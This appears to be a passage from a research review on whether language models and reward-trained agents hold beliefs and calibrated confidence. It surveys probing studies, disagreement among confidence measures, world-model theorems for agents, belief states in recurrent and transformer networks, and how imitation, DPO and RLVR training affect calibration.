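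Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. Post-training makes a model play one character, the helpful assistant, most of the time, but it can still play others, and switching between them seems to change its internal representations as well as its words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B, a chatbot from Google. Their training examples included prompts that told the model it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not just follow the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, or praises chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the probe's readings inverted, so that false answers registered as factual. Its readings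 for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

The stable science readings are compatible with the role-play account, since a chatbot character that thinks it is a god can still think that sound needs air. But they do show that a change of character leaves some readings largely unchanged.

### One question, several confidences

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) makes a third argument, based on measurement. If several measures all estimated one underlying confidence, they would rise and fall together. They don't, so they can't all estimate the same thing.

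Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and sent one of four follow-up messages after each answer. The table shows the average change in four measures. Likelihood is the probability of the answer's tokens, averaged so that length doesn't matter. The probe was fitted to the first answers and not changed afterward. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

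| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After the wrong suggestion, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and barely changed for P(True) (0.22 to 0.20). A researcher using only one of these measures could have reported that misleading a model improves its calibration, worsens it or barely changes it. The measures also disagreed on four other models, though not in exactly this pattern.

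Ghosh and colleagues found that their three ways of asking models for their confidence barely agreed. Stated confidence was just as weakly related to the models' activations, with a correlation of 0.086 between it and a probe of those activations that predicted whether ten sampled answers would agree. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In 26.8% of those cases, the same model declined to answer when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, although declining makes sense only if the model is less than 67% confident.

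Even a single measure of a model's confidence can change with the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of each answer after different text, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context changed whether stated or token confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). The ranking of answers by token confidence also changed, since its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

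These measures could disagree this widely and still reflect one real quantity, because many other things affect them too. Token probability, for example, depends on wording as well as truth. A bare question probably invites a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer unlikely however sure the model is. In Tran's data, before the user's follow-up, likelihood, the probe and P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs near 0.85. Only stated confidence was close to chance, at 0.56. It is hard to see how three such different measures could do this if the network held no information about its own correctness.

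Michael and colleagues found closer agreement between stated and token confidence, which had similar ECEs in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. This is weak evidence against the sceptic, because similar averages can hide disagreement on individual questions. The models had also reasoned before answering, and once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C becomes very probable however uncertain the model was. The argument from measurement does establish that treating one measure as *the* confidence of a model requires a reason.

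### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers behind the negation test, later proposed what would count as such a reason. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs read from the state are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
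| Coherence | Negations get opposite verdicts, paraphrases get the same one, and probabilities obey the usual rules |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works for every subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output |

The failed probes of 2023 met the first condition on ordinary statements but failed the second. The inversions that Lampinen and colleagues found are evidence that the third is not met, because Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly treat a direction that flips when the subject matter changes as a different way of storing truth.

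Use matters because a probe can be accurate without reading a belief. Somebody whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares on his own view. Experimenters test for use by intervening on the activations. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was relying on that state. The result may hold only at that point in the conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing along the same direction could have very different effects at different points.

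All four conditions concern a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change over time, so a state could satisfy every condition and still respond badly to evidence. Their earlier paper suggests a test that could detect this. If a researcher tells a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, a probe should give "the ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. If the researcher adds that somebody has removed two yellow balls, the probability should rise to 0.5.

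Interpretivists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that a creature's beliefs are, roughly, the ones that make the best sense of what it says and does, so a belief need not be an identifiable inner state. For example, someone who would rather receive a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. The interpreter starts by assuming that the subject is mostly right about obvious things, because interpretation couldn't begin otherwise.

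Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that interpretivism would work for language models, which can't collect on a bet and in 2024 did little besides produce text. Models that search, write software and play games have since provided much more behaviour to interpret, and some theorists try to infer an agent's world model from its choices alone. Interpretivists agree with the sceptic that there is no belief apart from behaviour. But they deny that each question creates its own belief, because one set of beliefs has to make sense of all the answers.

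### A flat-earther who tracks satellites

Suppose a model is prompted to play a staunch flat-earther. It answers that the Earth is flat when asked about its shape, but it answers correctly when asked when and where a satellite will next pass overhead. This raises the question of what the model believes about the Earth's shape.

The prediction depends heavily on the Earth's shape. A satellite in a circular orbit of radius $r$ takes

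$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}}$$

to go round, where $GM$ is about 398,600 km³/s² for the Earth. At a height of 400 km, $r$ is about 6,771 km and $T$ is 92 minutes. Meanwhile the Earth turns by about 23 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator that much further west. A model could have memorised a timetable for a famous satellite. If it also gets an invented one right, at 800 km and with a period of 101 minutes, it must be using a round, turning Earth or some calculation that gives the same results.

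Shanahan and colleagues could describe this as a badly written character, a flat-earther with an astronomer's skills. An interpretivist would look for one set of beliefs that explains both replies. "It takes the Earth to be round and is playing a part" explains them easily, while "it takes the Earth to be flat" would make every correct prediction a coincidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions require an intervention. If altering the state that a probe reads as "the Earth is round" changed what the model said about the Earth but not its satellite predictions, the probe would have found something that controls what the model says, not the picture of the planet it uses to make predictions.

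In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Ptolemaic astronomer. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The probes did especially badly when true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue. Further tests showed that many of them strongly tracked other things, such as whether an answer was likely or followed instructions. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, separated true from false best overall. The difference between true and false could therefore still be detected while the models were in character.

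One of the three models was Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues had seen factuality invert. The results may differ because a long conversation changes more than a one-line prompt does, or because the earlier probe partly measured something other than truth. A sceptic can also point out that von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as whatever the helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This definition makes one character the standard for the others, and doesn't show that the model has beliefs apart from the characters it plays.

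The satellite case is harder for the sceptic to explain than any probe result, because calculations that assume a flat Earth get the satellite's passes wrong whatever character the model is playing. The case is evidence that the model has a belief about the Earth's shape, but it doesn't show precisely how confident the model is, since a model that was 80% sure would make the same predictions as one that was 99.9% sure.

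### Facts that don't depend on an inner belief

Much of the evidence on calibration would still hold even if models had no beliefs apart from how they are questioned. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for probabilities on the same questions, using the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Those scores describe how each model performed on those questions under that prompt. They would be just as useful for deciding which model's stated probabilities to trust in similar conditions, even if, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues allow, they partly reflect how the request was framed.

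On this view, responsiveness to evidence can still be described as how a model's outputs change with its inputs. This requires no assumption about what lies between them. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, for example, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Even the recovery of calibration after post-training can be restated as a fact about what a fixed map extracts from a chatbot's activations.

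A sceptic would have to give up comparisons in which both the training objective and the way of asking differ, such as one between a base model's token probabilities and a chatbot's stated confidence. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't always solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with its chatbot version in this way, but had to abandon the comparison because the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels it was offered, "certain" and "no idea".

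## What a reward-trained agent has to know about its world

The view that an agent with demanding goals must have accurate beliefs rests on an informal argument and on Good's theorem, which proves that free evidence helps an agent that uses it properly. Neither proves that an agent needs the evidence to succeed, since it might do well through habit or a rule of thumb that happens to suit its surroundings. Since 1970, theorists have tried to close this gap by proving that anything that controls its environment well enough must contain a model of it. Such a proof would also avoid the problem of how to ask an AI system about its confidence, because it would start from what the system achieves.

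### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes a system and responds to it, and the outcome depends on both the system and the response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather.

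Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) explains that the proof shows, under several strong assumptions, only that a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as a model, even if the response is the same for every state. For example, a night watchman might keep thieves out by locking the gate every evening, however many thieves are about. His routine would count as a model of the thieves, though nobody could learn anything about them from it.

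Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies to many more systems. Whenever an agent successfully regulates something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. These beliefs depend on someone's interpretation of the agent, as they do for the interpretivists. Virgo and colleagues accept that the agent's model may be trivial, so the watchman might satisfy the theorem with a single belief that never changes.

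The watchman needs to know little about his world because he has one task, and one response is enough for it. Later theorists therefore assumed that the agent succeeds at many tasks that require different responses.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and has to keep deciding well after a wide range of changes to the process that produces its data. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible. If regret stays low under all the changes, then for almost all such tasks the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process, which describes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. For small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion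 to the regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%, and an agent with perfect judgement leaves it at home on an ordinary day. An experimenter tells the agent that a rain machine will switch on with probability $r$, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the total chance is $r + (1-r)p$. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella when $r$ passes 2/7 has revealed, without stating a probability, that $p$ is 0.3, because $2/7 + 5/7 \times 0.3 = 0.5$.

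This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes games and most robot tasks. Richens and colleagues proved a counterpart for agents whose decisions do affect it. The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

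The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth $n$ is a chain of $n$ of these, and a goal can also offer a choice between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for each goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

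Experimenters can use either-or goals to infer an agent's probabilities from its choices. Suppose they want to know the probability the agent assigns to a sticky door opening when pushed. They tell it to press one of two buttons and then push the door 10 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press.

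If the door opens on 70% of pushes, it has a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times in 10 pushes and a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times. A perfect agent therefore presses the right button when $r$ is 6 and the left button when $r$ is 7. Experimenters who see it switch there can conclude that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, a switch between 69 and 70 would narrow this range to between about 69.4% and 70.4%.

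An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With a failure rate of 20%, it can afford to press the worse button only when that button has at least a 44% chance of success. Richens and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error of the recovered probability $\hat{P}$:

$$\bigl|\hat{P} - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
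|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 51 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 20% | 201 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 90% | 1,601 | 0.056 |
| 1% | 20% | 201 | 0.011 |

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) counts two subgoals for each trial and one for the opening move, so depths of 51 and 201 correspond to 25 and 100 trials. Someone who watched 25 or 100 flips of a fair coin would estimate its probability of heads with a standard error of 0.10 or 0.05. An agent's choices can thus reveal about as much as a record of that many trials.

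The third row of the table, perhaps the most surprising, shows that an agent succeeding only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But in the last row, the error of 0.011 is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent might treat a 1% danger as a 2% danger or as no danger at all.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. In this environment, good average performance was still enough for the method to recover probabilities that were accurate on average, and the errors shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

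### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent can be optimal for all its goals even though an observer can learn nothing about any transition probability from its choices. For example, to open a door in one step, an agent only needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It will press the same button whether the two work 90% and 60% of the time or 3% and 2% of the time.

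Chatbot training that treats each prompt as a separate one-step problem seems closer to this case, while agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks are closer to the one the first theorem covers.

The proof of the first theorem relies on a peculiar kind of goal, as well as on length. Asking an agent to choose between "at most 70 openings" and "more than 70 openings" is very close to asking how often the door opens, so an agent that handles all such choices well must know the answer. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of these goals, and they think other sets of simple tasks would work too. But their theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is superb at chess and has no other goal, even though chess is the sort of goal people usually mean by a demanding one.

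### The price of a wrong bet

The theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random. An agent that chose its button by flipping a coin would know nothing about the door, yet it would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. A failure rate of 50% is therefore not evidence of knowledge if the agent may randomise. Cifuentes proved that any lower failure rate is still evidence of knowledge, although the bound on the agent's error is weaker. At depth 201, with a true probability of 50% and a failure rate of 20%, the largest possible error is about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that never randomises.

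Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, went further by assuming only that the agent does well on average. The argument starts from a single bet. One side wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, and the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$. The best possible agent wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$. Choosing the worse side reduces the chance of winning by $2m$, so the agent's regret, as a share of the best possible result, is

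$$\delta = \frac{w \cdot 2m}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

The table shows how often an agent with a regret of 5% can choose the worse side.

| True odds | $m$ | Regret from always choosing the worse side | Wrong choices allowed at 5% regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.40 | 89% | 6% |
| 75/25 | 0.25 | 67% | 7.5% |
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 33% | 15% |
| 52/48 | 0.02 | 7.7% | 65% |

An agent with low regret has to know which side is likelier when the odds are 90/10. When they are 52/48, it can guess wrong more often than a coin-flipper with little effect on its regret. Nayebi uses this to derive an average version of the theorem on transition probabilities. This version makes weaker assumptions, so its guarantee is also weaker. For a regret of 5% and 100 trials, the average error could be as high as about 0.24.

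Knowing which side of a bet is more likely falls far short of calibration. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same best bet in every situation even though the probabilities behind the bets differ. An agent could therefore bet perfectly without distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

The probabilities do show when the alternatives vary. Nayebi lets the agent either bet on an event or take a lottery ticket that wins with probability $\lambda$. An agent that gives the event a 70% chance should prefer the bet when $\lambda$ is below 0.7 and the ticket when it is above. Suppose experimenters offer $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and average regret is $\bar\delta$. If they read the agent's probability off the point where it switches, the mean squared error is at most

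$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. With a regret of 1%, it can be 15 points, which is a lot of miscalibration for an agent doing almost as well as possible. With a single lottery, the bound is 50 points even if regret is zero, so it is almost uninformative.

This is the reverse of the earlier calculation with sure payments: an agent that loses little under varied stakes can't be badly miscalibrated.

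### What the agent has to remember

So far the agent could mostly see the state of its world. When part of the state is hidden, an agent can still act optimally if it tracks its belief state. This textbook result doesn't establish whether an agent could act optimally while tracking less information.

Nayebi shows that an agent can't do well if it forgets too much of what it has observed. Suppose two mornings look equally clear, but earlier observations put the chance of a nearby rain front at 80% on the first and 20% on the second. An agent that remembers nothing from before that morning has to make the same bet on both, and whatever it bets, its average regret is 37.5%. To do much better, it must have something in memory that differs between the two mornings. A single yes-or-no entry would be enough, and it wouldn't have to record either probability.

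Nayebi also concludes that two agents trained in different ways must sort past experiences into the same groups if both have almost no regret on the same bets and neither remembers more than the bets require. One agent's memory is then a relabelling of the other's. This comes close to proving that different objectives lead to the same beliefs, but the groups record only whether each bet is clearly good, clearly bad or too close to matter, so the two agents could still differ in how confident they are. Real networks also don't meet the memory condition, because they remember plenty that they don't need.

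*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for agents that don't know which of several worlds they are in. If two worlds look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each. If one action works in both worlds, the theorem doesn't require the memories to differ.

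They illustrated this with a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. An agent can find out by trying one arm and coming back, which slightly reduces its reward. Yamin and colleagues trained agents with different kinds of memory and fitted a probe to predict from an agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position at the fork from the activations and the chosen action. The baseline in the last column ignores the activations.

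| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits to the fork | Decoder error (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, positions only | 75% | 97% | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 (0.48) |

On the first visit to the fork, when there was no evidence yet, the probe was right 48% of the time for every agent, which is about chance. After an agent with memory had tried an arm, the probe could almost always identify the agent's world from its activations. The agent without memory succeeded less often than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm, because conflicting training at the fork often meant it failed to commit to an arm before time ran out.

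None of these agents was close enough to perfect for the theorem to apply, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without confirming it. A recurrent agent that received the answer in its input still succeeded only 78% of the time, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from training difficulties rather than missing knowledge. One test move reveals with certainty which world the agent is in, so the agent then needs memory to tell the two worlds apart, but not calibrated confidence.

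### Beliefs in networks that learn from reward

Other experiments used tasks in which uncertainty lasts longer. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. The networks learned through Q-learning to predict the total future reward for each available action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest prediction. The training objective did not include beliefs. Because the experimenters knew the rules of each environment, they could compute the correct belief state, or a close approximation, and measure how much information the hidden state contained about it.

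In one task, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, then walks down a 50-step corridor before choosing. Identifying one of the 102 possible combinations of position and treasure location takes up to 6.67 bits of information. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Reward and information about the beliefs rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82.

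This corridor requires memory but involves no real uncertainty. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, and a mountain task in which it senses only its altitude, with some noise. The pattern was the same, but the correlations were lower, at about 0.55 and 0.59.

They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them along with its other observations. As training went on, the hidden states came to contain more information about the variables that mattered and less about those that didn't. This continued long after the agent had learned to act optimally. The hidden states never lost all information about the irrelevant variables. With four such variables, they still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones,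 because there was so much more to know about them.

The metric used here, mutual information, does not measure calibration, and neither does AUROC. The result is therefore good evidence that learning from reward makes a network keep the information it needs, but not that the network weighs that information correctly.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at how such beliefs change. It simulates an experiment in which mice smell an odour and usually receive a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The drink always comes in one version but fails to come 10% of the time in the other, so a mouse still waiting in the second version should gradually become less confident that it will come. If the mouse has received nothing by the time half of all delivered drinks would have arrived, the chance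 that none is coming has risen from 10% to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)$, or about 18%. After 2.8 seconds it is 100%.

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 50 units only to predict future reward at each moment. They then looked for a linear map from each network's activations to the correct belief state, which has 25 components. The map explained 61% of the variation in the beliefs when the drink always came and 67% when it sometimes didn't, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The networks' activity also changed over time much as the beliefs should. When experimenters withheld the drink, the networks trained with occasional missing drinks returned to their resting state soon after 2.8 seconds. The networks trained with a drink every time took longer, and how long varied between networks. Their training had not depended on what they did when no drink came.

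However, networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, and their activations matched the beliefs much less well. The task can therefore be solved without a belief state, although networks with spare capacity tend to develop something like one.

These two experiments are weaker evidence against the view that calibration comes from the loss function than they may seem. The networks learned from reward by predicting it, and their training penalised the squared error of the predictions. When the reward is either 1 or 0, that penalty works like the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. A supporter of the loss-function view could say that the networks formed beliefs about whatever affects reward because their loss was a proper scoring rule.

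A cleaner test would use policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to reward and don't have to predict anything. Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from these methods but left testing them to future work. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives reason to doubt that expectation. It describes policy gradients as a sparse and indirect way of teaching a network which parts of a belief to keep, and treats which parts an agent needs as an open question.

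### Belief states in networks that learn to predict

Networks trained to predict text-like sequences can benefit from keeping more information than reward-trained agents need. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from simple random processes. One process repeats three steps: a 0, a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point must infer from the digits which step comes next.

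Suppose the observer has seen 0 and then 1. The fixed part of the pattern must have just ended, so the next digit is random. If the observer has instead seen 1 and then 0, either the pattern is about to start again or its opening 0 has just appeared, and the two are equally likely. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But the observer's beliefs about the current position in the pattern differ, and so do the right predictions for later digits. After 0 and then 1, for example, the digit after next is certain to be 0.

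A network that tracked only what it needed to predict the next digit could treat the two cases alike. Shai and colleagues tested this on a more complicated process with 36 distinct belief states, many of which call for the same prediction of the next token. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct belief states. Distances between the mapped activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) and were explained much less well by differences in next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions it didn't need for predicting the next token.

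In another process, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The same fractal appeared in the activations and became sharper during training. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting the map, the fractal disappeared, so the fitting alone could not have produced it.

The networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained on reward gradually stopped tracking the drifting variables. A network trained to predict all of its observations would have needed to track them, because they determined some of the readings. A network trained on reward can thus have good beliefs about what affects its reward and almost none about the rest, yet it might look as knowledgeable on the original task as a network trained on prediction.

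It is harder to say how large the difference is in practice. The experiments used different architectures, tasks and measures, so comparing the 0.95 from Shai and colleagues with the 67% from Hennig and colleagues can't show that prediction produces better beliefs. All the networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and their worlds were simple enough for the experimenters to compute the right answer.

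### Knowledge that an agent may not use

Even where a theorem proves that an agent has a world model, that model may not be a belief. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that turns situations and goals into actions. They don't claim that the agent plans with the model, or make any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

A printed table listing the right button for every value of $r$ would pass their test for the sticky door, because an experimenter could work out from it that the door opens about 70% of the time. But the 70% figure wouldn't appear in the table, and the table couldn't be used on its own to make a new decision, such as whether it is worth paying to have the door repaired. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows how can extract the information from the agent. Whether the agent can extract it too depends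 on its internal workings.

Probes have the same weakness. Hennig and colleagues could read beliefs fairly well from some networks whose connections were still random, because a large enough random network keeps traces of its recent inputs, and a linear map can recover the beliefs from those traces. Only the way the activity changed over time clearly separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model must *use* a state for it to count as a belief is meant to rule out such cases, and testing it requires an intervention.

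In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure. Bush and colleagues fitted simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when they used the agent's activations than when they used the board alone.

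Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan. In some levels, Bush and colleagues could watch the agent start on an obvious route, find that it didn't work and replace it with a longer one. By changing the activations that represented the plan, they could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one, which shows that the agent was acting on these predictions. But in Sokoban the player can see everything and nothing happens by chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that learns from reward also acts on well-calibrated probabilities.

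## What happens to calibration when only the objective changes

To measure how an objective affects calibration, an experimenter should train copies of one network on the same data and change only the objective. Much more than the objective changed in the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the original plots showing that GPT-4's option probabilities on MMLU questions were well calibrated before post-training and poorly calibrated afterwards. The model had not become less able, since the base model and the version trained with human feedback did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

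The plots can't show why calibration got worse, because OpenAI withheld the training method and how it built the dataset. Post-training of this kind usually adds new example answers, a reward model fitted to human choices and a reinforcement learning algorithm, and any of these could have been the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), for instance, cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. That would be a flaw in the reward, which a better reward might remove.

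### Three objectives on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* removes several of these possible causes. Amazon researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with imitation, DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, each time for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven benchmarks. For questions with fixed options, they measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

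| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Calibration error fell under both GRPO and DPO, although the abstract says they degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. The error fell mainly because accuracy rose, since a model that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated by being right more often. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment is better evidence that training on log loss repairs calibration than that training on reward damages it.

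The repair made a practical difference in a system the researchers built to look up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0% or 100%. After imitation, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

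This success is partly a result of the study's design. The training data included the "Is this answer correct?" questions, so imitation training applied a proper scoring rule to the same Yes-or-No probabilities that the researchers later measured. This result is expected if calibration comes from the loss function, but it doesn't show that imitation training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

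### A final answer that copies the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with RLVR on tasks with single-token answers, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One set of models was trained on 500 commonsense questions, and another on 500 prompts to be labelled safe or unsafe. Imitation applied log loss to the correct token. RLVR, again using GRPO, gave a reward of 1 for a correct final token and 0 otherwise. Confidence was the probability of the final token. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for the largest model.

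| Test | Before | Imitation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (new to the model) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest (new to the model) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

A model that was completely certain of every answer would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The RLVR model comes close. On XSTest, for example, it got 13.8% of answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.135. During training, its calibration error fell by about as much as its error rate.

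To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models before fine-tuning. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, the models gave the final token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Then, if a model had labelled a prompt "safe", they replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to "unsafe" on a different prompt, and let the model finish. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the final token stayed close to 1.

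The final token only repeats the label already reached in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to that label, and reasoning about a different question can still point to a label very clearly. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning could not have fixed the calibration, because there were almost no moderately confident responses to reward. Even if there had been, the reward would not have favoured them, since a correct token receives 1 whatever its probability.

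The models in this comparison differed in more than their objective, because the RLVR models reasoned before answering and the models trained by imitation answered immediately. In earlier tests of base models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can harm calibration without any change in training, so part of the gap in the table may come from reasoning rather than from reward.

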